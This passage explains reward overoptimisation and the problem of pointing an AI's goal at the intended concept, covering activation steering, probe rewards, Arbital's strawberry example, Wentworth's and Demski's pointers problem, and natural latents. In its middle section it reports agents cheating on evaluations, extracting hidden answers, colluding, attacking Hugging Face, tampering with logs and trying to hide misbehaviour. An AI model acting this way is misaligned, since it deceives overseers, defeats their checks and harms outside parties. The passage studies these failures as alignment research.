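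Wahi also cites two papers from 2024 in which models exploited a score by revising their work in response to feedback, with no change to their weights. Liu and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. The paper's often-quoted 25-fold gap comes from one example about engagement on social media, and Wahi warns against applying it elsewhere. The studies use different tasks, scorers and budgets, so they can't show which method is safest.

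In practice, developers combine these methods. An edited prompt can make an exploit more common, selection can then favour it, and training on the selected outputs can make it permanent. Checking only the last step could miss changes that earlier steps introduced.

Optimising a very simple scorer can produce extreme results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how a GPT model was trained to write text that a sentiment scorer would rate highly. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the model learned to steer its text towards one whatever the prompt. This is an anecdote without a published curve, but it shows how a single rewarded feature can displace the topic.

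### Pushing a network along a concept direction

Researchers can look for the intended concept inside a network instead of training an external scorer. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. To find a direction for honesty, researchers subtract the average activations on dishonest text from the average on honest text. *Activation steering* adds a multiple α of this direction to the activations while the model writes. The distance along the direction is the proxy score, and α measures the optimisation pressure.

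A simple case shows why strong steering damages the text. If the addition takes place just before the network computes its word probabilities, then

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(α*s*),

where *s* measures how strongly the direction favours a word. This has the same form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose the word that fits a sentence is 1,000 times as probable as a word associated with honesty, whose *s* is higher by 1. At α = 3 the fitting word is still about 50 times as probable. At α = 7 the honesty word is slightly ahead, and at α = 10 it is 22 times as probable. Since the same words gain at every position, the output eventually stops depending on the prompt.

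*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model of this kind and checks its predictions on a range of language models. Beyond some steering strength, the probability concentrates on a few tokens or the prompt loses its influence. Below that strength is a range where the concept becomes more prominent with a tolerable loss of quality.

That range can be narrow in larger models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful behaviour on 313 prompts. At strength 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one was also harmful enough to count. Only 63 were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5. A count of coherent harmful responses would therefore be low at strength 1 because the steering had little effect, and low at strength 5 because few responses were coherent. The paper does not claim that these strengths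 would have the same effect elsewhere.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured how far Qwen3.6-27B's activations moved along the directions for honesty and compassion. As the strength of uniform steering increased, the activations kept moving further along these directions, while the quality of the text declined. Someone looking only at the activations would have thought the model was becoming steadily more honest.

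Strong steering seems to make the concept itself fade from the text for some concepts and methods but not others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that most personality traits, as rated by automated evaluators, were most visible at low to moderate steering strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A minority of traits, mainly those of style or format, benefited from stronger steering, perhaps because a format can survive in text that no longer makes sense.

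*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler components, to steer a model towards seven types of question. The match with the intended type improved as steering strength increased, and exceeded 0.9 out of 1 for four of the types. Fluency, which the steering direction did not represent, held up at moderate strengths in most cases but fell at high ones.

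Steering is a crude form of optimisation because it changes the activations directly instead of searching for good text that would produce them. Optimising an input does not interfere with the network, but it can also fail, as happened with the altered dog pictures in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

### Training against a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's activations. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes for hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. The model learned to retract or correct claims in its own responses. Its reward was the probe's score multiplied by separate scores for readability and staying on topic, so gibberish that scored well on the probe would earn little reward.

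The training reduced hallucinations, but the paper attributes only 10% of the reduction to the model hallucinating less in the first place. It attributes 35% to corrections inserted while the model was still writing its response, and 13% to corrections that resolved false claims. The result shows that a probe can be a useful training target over 360 steps. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn honesty from a probe under heavy optimisation pressure, because much of the benefit came from the correction procedure.

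The probe also read the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The trained model could therefore raise its score only by writing different text, which makes this probe much like an ordinary reward model. If a probe read the activations of the model being trained, training could also shift those activations until the probe scored the text as honest, without making the text any less false.

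### Agents that study their scorer

A model can learn to pad its reports without knowing that a grader exists. A system that knowingly pursues the score might instead find out how the grader works and act on what it finds. If the firm replaced its grader with one that penalised length, a model with a habit of padding would keep padding until further training changed it, while a system pursuing the score would look for the new grader's weaknesses.

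The small models in the controlled experiments look more like the first case. When Wang, Du and colleagues examined pairs of responses with similar gold scores but very different proxy scores, they found formatting, summaries and disclaimers, but little self-praise and no text addressed to the grader.

Evaluations of larger agents have found behaviour closer to the second case. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

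| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The three estimates use the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and estimates above 270 hours are far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

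A model that extracts an answer may be pursuing the score, or it may be careless and treat any available file as fair to use. METR also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is stronger evidence that a model is pursuing the score, because it makes sense only if the model considers what an observer might find. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

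An incident in July 2026 gives a clearer example of agents studying their scorer. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, when many of them began working together on an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to a post with the same title by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

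According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked. This motive alone could be innocent, since an agent might need to know what counts as a solution, but tampering with logs and trying to get cheats accepted are much harder to explain innocently. Motives inferred from transcripts still call for some caution, and the summary reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

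Neither investigation measured how this behaviour changed as training continued, so neither provides an overoptimisation curve. The agents may have learned a general goal of scoring well or a narrower habit of inspecting whatever checks their work, and both would produce much of the same behaviour in these tests. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

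## The pointing problem of saying what in the world a goal refers to

A grade on a report is meant to provide information about the report, but it also reflects the grader, so a system that learns from grades could end up with a goal about either one. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* explains this problem using a much simpler task, putting a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam.

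### One set of labels, several possible goals

To teach the system what counts as success, one person places objects on the pedestal and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each label comes at the end of a causal chain. A farm grows the strawberry, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, decides what it is and presses the button. The webcam image is on a side branch of this chain.

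If every object in training is either a real strawberry or nothing like one, a learner could take almost any point in the chain as its goal and still fit all the labels. The table lists some of these points, each with something unintended that would satisfy the resulting goal. It also shows which goals fit two labels given by mistake. In one case the watcher takes a plastic strawberry for a real one, and in the other she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal.

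| What the learner takes the labels to be about | What else would satisfy the goal | Fits the label on the plastic strawberry? | Fits the label on the scarf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things from a strawberry farm | An empty crate from the farm | No | No |
| A strawberry on the pedestal (intended) | – | No | No |
| The webcam image | A screen showing a strawberry | Yes | No |
| The watcher's belief | A convincing plastic strawberry | Yes | No |
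| The button | A small robot that presses the button | Yes | Yes |

Points later in the chain to the button reflect more of the watcher's mistakes. Arbital concludes that once a system understands the whole chain, the concept that best fits the labels will always be "whatever makes the button be pressed".

Fit is not the only thing that decides what a learner settles on, though. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, one of them a slip. The hypothesis "a strawberry, with one error in a thousand" gives these labels a log-probability of

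999 ln 0.999 + ln 0.001 ≈ −7.9,

while "the button" fits them all perfectly and scores 0. The button hypothesis is therefore about 2,700 times as likely on the evidence. A learner that prefers simple concepts would still choose the strawberry if the button concept took more than about 11 extra bits to describe. With 10,000 labels and ten slips, it would have to take 114 extra bits. A preference for simplicity can protect the intended concept for a while, but the advantage in fit grows with the data and the difference in simplicity does not.

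More labels may not help if the system can influence them. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic counts, the watcher is fooled and presses the button, and the result is also positive if the system presses the button itself. Adding a third person with an override button would only give the system someone else to fool or bypass. Asking people about hypothetical cases is safer because nobody has to build the fake.

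Designers could also make the system stay close to the plans it saw in training, such as buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Or they could forbid the learner to use its model of the watcher. Arbital warns that the learner might still reach the forbidden concept through a description of the object so detailed that it amounts to "whatever would fool her". Limiting the concept's complexity might prevent this. These suggestions still need testing, and a test on a weak system could mislead. A system that knows about fruit but not about people cannot yet have a goal about the watcher's belief, so the problem might first appear after the system becomes more capable.

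### Changing what the feedback is about

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) works through a series of fixes for a system that learns from examples how to build bridges.

In the simplest design, the designers use a classifier to detect whether the camera input shows a bridge being built. The system can satisfy this classifier by playing a video of a bridge being built in front of the camera. The designers can add examples of that trick to the training data, labelled as failures, but they cannot anticipate every trick, and the rest of the system may keep learning while the classifier stays the same.

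A better design separates the world model from the goal. The system first learns a model of its surroundings solely to make good predictions. The classifier then evaluates states of that model instead of camera images. The model represents a video of a bridge differently from a real bridge, so the system should reject this kind of trick even if it never appeared in the training examples.

But the classifier could still learn the wrong category, such as "the situations that people recorded as examples of bridge-building for this system", which fits the labels at least as well as "building a bridge". No negative example can rule this category out, because people would have to label the same situation as both positive and negative. In CoinRun, moving the coin separated the two goals, but here the rival goal is defined by the labels themselves, so every new label fits it.

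Demski's last design has people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. People might consider an imaginary world in which a bridge goes up and nobody labels anything. If they count this as bridge-building, the hypothesis about recorded examples is wrong. The system would have to describe such worlds in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem. Demski is also not sure exactly how the method should work.

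He sees a similar progression in his first post on stable pointers, from 2017, which was about systems that try to do what people want. A system that maximises its predicted reward has a reason to seize control of the reward signal, a behaviour known as *wireheading*. A system that judges plans by its current utility function does not have that reason, because seizing the signal does not in itself score well under that function. But if the function measures how much a person likes the plan, the system can gain by manipulating the person. A system that seeks approval for each action separately, without planning for overall approval, avoids this incentive. It depends on an accurate model of the person's judgement, however, and may be less capable than a system that plans ahead.

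### Goals that depend on latent variables

The bridge example assumes that the system's world model contains bridges. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) examines what happens when one agent's goal depends on concepts that another agent's model may not contain.

Wentworth models a person as choosing the action *a* that maximises expected utility,

E[*u*(X) | *a*],

where X stands for all the variables in the person's own world model. The expectation covers the effects of taking the action. Most of these variables are latent. People do not observe trees, cars or the happiness of others directly, but infer them from light and sound, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

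A person can act on *u* without calculating it. If utility is a sum *f*(X₁) + *f*(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃, they need only compare *f*(X₃) for each option. The rest of the sum can include the happiness of people they will never think about.

The person also doesn't ever need to find out how much utility an action produced. In a later review of his essay, Wentworth imagines customers paying someone to engrave their names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. They would care whether their names were on it, but might never learn if somebody had left them off.

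People want others to be happy, not just to seem convincingly happy, so they value the actual state of the world rather than their estimate of it. Yet the inputs to *u* cannot be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The inputs are variables in a person's model of the world, and those variables may not match anything outside the model.

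In this formulation, the pointing problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and to define what "correspond" means. An AI system that tries to help using the person's world model inherits that model's mistakes and may predict badly, but if it uses a better model, the variables in the person's utility function may not be defined.

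Some variables clearly do have counterparts. Examining one tree gives information about other trees, so an alien with a very different world model could still notice the pattern. In later work on natural latents, Wentworth tries to specify when a variable has a counterpart.

### Hidden atrocities, ghosts and strangers

Suppose an AI system has people rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. One world contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The pictures probably will not show the genocide unless the system already treats it as important. People give low ranks to worlds whose pictures include news coverage of mass graves, so the system may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

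This case shows that optimising people's estimates is different from optimising what they value. But Wentworth points out that this explanation depends on there being a true value for the estimate to miss. It describes what follows from a bad pointer without establishing that a good one is possible.

Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures would avoid this failure. But people would then have to predict the effects of each action, which they may be unable to do, and their world model might not include some of the actions. For example, someone who lived before modern biology could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

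In the ghost case, we can't assume that a true value exists. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, no fact about the world determines how well a system has served that wish. More data would not help, because the variable doesn't refer to anything. The same is true of a person's concept of a perpetual motion machine, if such machines are impossible.

An observer cannot learn all of a person's values from their behaviour, even if the person is perfectly rational. Someone may value the happiness of real people they will never meet, but if nothing they do can affect that happiness, their choices give no evidence of how much they value it.

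Behaviour is also ambiguous about things that a person *can* affect. Let *o* be everything the person will observe, and define

*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(X) | *o*, *a*].

The average of *u*′ over the observations the person expects equals E[*u*(X) | *a*]. Someone who cares about *u* and someone who cares only about *u*′ will therefore always make the same choices, even though *u*′ depends only on observations and actions.

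For example, a donor wants a village to have clean water. The donor thinks this is 95% likely after seeing a photograph of a working pump and 10% likely without one. Giving to the charity most likely to send a photograph is the same as giving to the one most likely to fix the pump. An AI system that learned the goal "a photograph is worth 0.95 and no photograph is worth 0.10" would predict the donor's choices perfectly. If it could forge photographs, it would score 0.95 while the village had no clean water. A donor who knew about the forgeries would stop trusting the photographs, but the system would still score them at 0.95.

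### Demski's variations

Demski wrote *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) because readers of Wentworth's essay had different ideas of what its main issue was. He separates five problems that affect one another.

| Problem | Proposed approach | What the approach leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot evaluate whole worlds | Define what they would conclude with help, for example after an idealised debate | How to train a system to match the definition; debate also needs every bad plan to have an objection that somebody can state |
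| Nobody can write out human values in full | Give the system a shorter goal, such as learning those values and serving them | The system may be able to change the people it learns from |
| Behaviour fits many different values | Build in the assumptions that people use to understand each other | The system may not share people's concepts |
| The system's world model lacks a concept that people value | Translate between the two models | There may be no good translation |
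| A system that is unsure of people's values can influence them | Serve only the values that people hold now | The goal shifts whenever people change their minds |

More data would not solve the third problem. Someone who maximises *u* and someone who minimises −*u* choose the same actions, so the same behaviour fits both a sensible person and a person with the opposite values who always acts against them. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such errors.

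Demski regards the fourth problem as the main subject of Wentworth's essay, and illustrates it with depression. People speak of depression as one hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose people could think of it only as a single condition, while an AI system modelled every link in the cluster but had no variable for depression as a whole. The system should be better at helping than any person. Yet if its goal is to change people's estimate of depression, it may persuade them that the depression is cured without curing it. If it adopts their model instead, it loses the advantage of its more detailed one.

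Demski objects to the obvious approach of translating "depression" into the system's model, because a system that always uses the best available translation will use a bad one when no good one exists. He would prefer the system to follow models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. For example, a patient may believe that an expert psychiatrist judges the severity of depression better than the patient can, even without understanding how. The criterion is whether the patient expects the expert's estimate to match the truth. Agreement with the patient's own estimate would be the wrong target, because the expert could achieve it by deceiving the patient.

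People must still decide what counts as a better model of something that may not exist as a single thing, and the ghost case has the same difficulty. Demski notes that this difficulty is harmless if people already know how they would adjust on learning that there are no ghosts, but serious if honesty, diligence and family duty all rest on pleasing one's ancestors. People might then keep these values without the old justification, drop them all, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. If they would not trust their own first reaction, predicting it perfectly would not settle what a system should do. A commenter replied that most people's motives do not depend on any one such belief, so losing it would leave most of their behaviour unchanged. That seems right for ghosts in most modern societies, but it is less reassuring for concepts such as personal identity, on which many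 other values depend.

For the fifth problem, Demski also considers having the system ignore its influence on people when it plans. Suppose it must not manipulate Sally, who hears everything Ben hears and is just as suggestible. The system would plan as if its words affected Ben but not Sally. That assumption is false, so its plans could fail.

### When the world model itself changes

A goal may also stop referring to anything when the system's model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states or objects in its *ontology*, or account of what exists. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the function may no longer be defined, which de Blanc called an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature,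 which it defines by the motion of atoms. After it switches to quantum physics, its model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

An agent whose goal refers only to its own sensory input never has this problem, because the possible inputs stay the same. De Blanc rejected this solution because designers care about the outside world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for it.

His method looks for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and gives the new state the expected utility of the old states it maps to. To find φ, the method also uses a map in the opposite direction. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. The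 method chooses the maps that minimise the total KL divergence between the direct and translated predictions.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that can move left or right in a corridor and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its model of the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The first row of the table is De Blanc's result, and the other rows apply the same map to different goals.

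| Original goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand anywhere between the ends | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates cleanly because the right end produces its own observation in both models. A goal about one particular middle cell becomes partly ambiguous. Goals about many things people care about would probably become ambiguous too, since those things rarely produce observations unique to them.

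De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and is too slow for large ones. It always produces an answer, because φ must assign every new state to some mixture of old ones. If the old model contained happy and unhappy ghosts, the method would match them with something in the new model. Demski wants to avoid this kind of forced translation.

A review posted under Wentworth's essay notes how similar his problem is to De Blanc's and suggests avoiding the crisis by design. The agent would keep one rough, permanent model that defines its rewards. Every detailed theory it considers would have to come with a map from the theory's states to the rough model's states, so that rewards remain defined whichever theory turns out to be right. The designers would have to choose a rough model loose enough to fit worlds they had not imagined. The reviewer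 leaves open what the agent can learn when two theories predict the same observations.

### Finding a concept and rewarding it

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that very capable systems would probably understand English well. If so, people could find the counterpart of a concept by describing it in words. The remaining task, which Ngo called the "motivation problem", would be to make the system care about the concept. He compared a child who believes in ghosts with an alien who fully understands human happiness but doesn't care about it. These seem to be different problems, because only the alien's concept has a referent.

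Wentworth replied that a counterpart inside the system is not yet a pointer, because people must also know which variables it consists of, or have another way to single them out, before they can build a feedback signal that refers to them. Suppose engineers have trained a system to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The system may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with dangerous side effects that nobody will notice until the person has pressed the button.

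Ngo objected that on this view the pointer depends on how the system is motivated. A plain instruction would be enough for an alien that already obeys commands, but another might need labelled examples, and a third might need surgery on the right neurons. Wentworth answered that each case involves the same task of making sure the instruction, examples or neurons pick out the intended thing and nothing else. Getting the system to follow a correct specification is a separate problem.

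The two largely agree about the facts and differ over how much "pointing" covers. There are three separate questions: whether a concept has a counterpart, whether people can build a signal that singles it out, and whether training on that signal gives the system the intended goal. Language models' ability to understand instructions well is evidence mainly about the first question. Another commenter doubted even that a counterpart exists, because a system might use the phrase "fusion power generator" for a concept that leaves out the safety features people take for granted.

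### How a wrong referent and optimisation combine

Demski treats Goodhart's law as a background assumption of the pointing problem, not as part of it. Because of the law, a goal that is only close to the intended one is not enough. With little optimisation, a goal about the watcher's belief leads to almost the same behaviour as a goal about strawberries, since the easiest way to make her believe there is a strawberry is usually to fetch one.

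Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the plans a system might draw put a real strawberry on the pedestal, 0.1% produce a flawless plastic one, and the rest fail. A sound pointer gives 1 to a real strawberry and 0 to anything else. A faulty pointer scores how sure the watcher would be, so it gives 0.95 to a real strawberry, which may have blemishes, 1 to the plastic one and 0 to a failure. The system uses best-of-*n*, drawing *n* plans and choosing the one with the highest score. With the faulty pointer, it produces a real strawberry only if at least one of the plans would produce one and none would produce a fake. The probability of this is 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

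| Chance of a real strawberry | *n* = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pointer | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faulty pointer | 30% | 96% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

The two pointers differ by no more than 0.05 on 99.9% of plans, so a trial with ten plans would hardly distinguish them. The error comes from the wrong referent, and it matters because the search finds the rare plans where the pointers differ more. With the sound pointer, the same search is almost entirely beneficial.

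Demski goes further, saying that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. That is too strong as a general rule, since harder selection keeps improving results when a score measures the right thing with independent normal errors. A wrong referent is more dangerous because its errors systematically favour plans that produce evidence of the target without the target itself, and such plans often take less effort. If every fake strawberry took more effort to produce than a real one and the score accounted for effort, the faulty pointer could be safe.

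Optimisation can also produce the wrong referent in the first place, because how well a concept fits the labels is a proxy for whether it is the intended concept. In the strawberry example, a learner that searches harder for a good fit moves from the strawberry to the watcher's belief and then to the button. Removing the slips from the data would remove the button's advantage, but if the watcher had never been wrong, the data would still not distinguish a strawberry from her belief in one.

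Judging whether a system has overoptimised also requires first saying what "true value" refers to. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one reader doubted that people have a single set of true values. He compared values to fractions that approximate π, where 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is *the* correct fraction. If he is right, whether a system has overoptimised may depend on which account of people's values one uses. This matters less in clear cases, since any reasonable account would count a hidden genocide as a loss.

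The firm's grader has both problems. Even if the firm removed the bonus for length, the grader would give two reports with the same words the same mark, whether or not their claims were true. A system that searched hard enough for high marks might therefore find a false report that reads better than any true one.

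## Whether an AI system that has the right concept can be aimed at it

A system more capable than the firm's grader might have its own concept of a true report, built from what it knows about companies and markets. The firm would then want to aim the system at that concept instead of at the grader's marks. But the firm would first need some reason to think the system's concept matches the firm's, because two world models can make the same predictions with different concepts.

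### When two world models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. The theorem makes two assumptions about them:

- *Agreement on observables*: both models assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
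- *Mediation*: each agent has a latent variable that accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Someone who knows the value of this latent learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁.

For example, X₁ and X₂ might be two sets of rolls of a die that may be loaded. The die's bias mediates between them, because the first set helps predict the second only through what it reveals about the bias.

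Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of a distant one.

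To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural. By redundancy, it equals some function *f*₁(X₁) and also some function *f*₂(X₂), so these two quantities are always equal. Now fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) are too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

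For the other direction, Bob may use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ must also determine Alice's latent.

Using X₁ as a latent would be strange for a gas, because Bob's only link between two chunks would be a complete record of one of them. It is reasonable when X₁ causes X₂ directly. In Demski's example of depression, if poor sleep directly caused low mood, a system could predict both perfectly with sleep as the mediator and would not need a variable for depression.

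A concept that fails the redundancy condition may still have a counterpart in a particular system, but the theorem does not guarantee one. Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be hard if they had not already picked out the likely meanings. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.

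### Two batches of coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂ bits, a mediator determines a redundant variable to within

ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

In their worked example, Carol starts out thinking that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely for a coin. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is heads if most flips came up heads and tails if most came up tails. She then flips it another 1,000 times and notes the new median.

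The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε₁ = 0. The median is approximately redundant, because the two batches have different medians only about 1.8% of the time. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so for roughly 6% of possible biases the median is close to equally likely to be heads or tails.

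The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Calculating that uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

This example illustrates the first half of the proof, but the median is not a natural latent. Two batches that both come up mostly heads have more in common than a majority of heads, since a coin that gives 900 heads in one batch will probably give about 900 in the next. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, because it explains the whole connection between the batches and either batch gives a good estimate of it, though 1,000 flips cannot determine it exactly.

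### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that any particular human value is a natural latent. Redundancy is a demanding condition, as the example of the donor shows. The donor thought clean water 95% likely with a photograph of the pump and 10% likely without one. If a photograph arrives half the time, the donor starts with almost exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about clean water and still has about 0.38 bits on average after learning whether a photograph arrived. That is more than six times the figure in the coin example, so clean water is not close to being a natural latent over photographs and some other source, such as clinic records.

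The conditions also apply to one fixed probability distribution, which an optimiser can change. If a system forged photographs, they would no longer be good evidence about the pump. A concept might therefore qualify as natural while the system only observes, but not once the system acts.

Even a perfect natural latent would not by itself let the firm aim its system at the intended target. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, but that function could be very complicated, and the proof gives no method for finding it inside a neural network. The theorem also covers only what the two agents know, so Bob could represent the temperature of a room exactly as Alice does without wanting to keep her warm.

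*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone learning the theory, criticises the theory's choice of examples. Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the interest in the theory comes from the hope that it will apply to human values. The post proposes a set of test cases that runs from balls and oranges, through dogs in general and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness. It leaves the mathematics for later posts, so it doesn't show whether the theory can handle these cases.

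Commenters on the post suggested harder cases. Chairs vary so much in shape that they may have in common only that one person can sit on them, which depends on human bodies and needs. Honesty may depend on who is communicating with whom. People who put out poisoned bait for ants deceive them, but few would call this dishonest, because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. One commenter worried that if honesty applies only between rough equals, a far more capable system might understand the concept perfectly and not apply it to people. Another pointed out that calling behaviour "honest" already implies that it is good, so two agents who disagree about what is good may also disagree about what is honest.

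Yudkowsky expects differences of this kind. He thinks an AI system would probably have a concept of electrons much like ours, because electrons are useful for prediction. He is less confident about concepts of what an agent can do, and even less confident about concepts that refer to the agent's own mind. For example, a system that never experiences effort might have no concept like "easy to understand".

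### Concepts that are only as precise as training required

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) discusses concepts that a system has only in a vague form. It opens with an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. A modern listener who wants to help could give a long explanation of current ideas about moral status, or could work out what the altruist was trying to find out and answer that. Either way, the listener has to decide what the altruist's concept corresponds to in a better account of the world.

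An AI system could face the same decision about its own goal. Training refines a concept only as far as the training objective requires. Suppose every false report in the firm's training data contained a wrong figure. The system might then learn a concept of truth that only separates these reports from the rest. As it learns more, it begins to notice whether a report's facts are selected misleadingly, whether its forecasts are sound and whether its sources support its claims. These three yes-or-no distinctions divide reports with correct figures into eight kinds. If all the true reports in training were of one kind, the system could include or exclude each of the other seven, which gives 2⁷ = 128 ways to continue the concept. Most would be contrived, but several would be reasonable, and the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

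This differs from the CoinRun experiment, where "go right" and "get the coin" were different goals that happened to fit the same levels. Here the firm could identify the right concept, connect the goal to it correctly and see good results for some time, but problems would start when the system's understanding improved.

A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* suggested choosing the plan that does best under its least favourable interpretation. Another pointed out that this rule can rank a plan no higher than a worse one. If one plan scores 5 under both of two interpretations and another scores 5 and 9, the rule ranks them equally because each has a worst score of 5. Adding the logarithms of the scores would favour the second plan. The same commenter doubted either rule would be practical, because the number of interpretations could grow too quickly for a system to check them all.

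A system's concepts may not need to match people's exactly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool image classifiers, yet the classifiers can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in training. Something similar might be true of a system's values. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop systems smarter than humans from seeking power over humans.

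### Redirecting a search inside the system

One proposal for aiming a system avoids rewards and labels altogether. It assumes that a capable system contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a target and looks for ways to reach it. As *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes the proposal, engineers would:

1. Find the system's internal concept for what they want, such as "what the user intends".
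2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that its target is that concept.

The first step requires tools that can reliably identify such concepts inside a network. The second may fail because the network may have no single search process. A system can plan faster if it learns shortcuts suited to particular tasks, and shortcuts for one target may be useless for another. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, expects the first highly capable systems to be a tangle of loosely connected parts with no distinct place for a goal.

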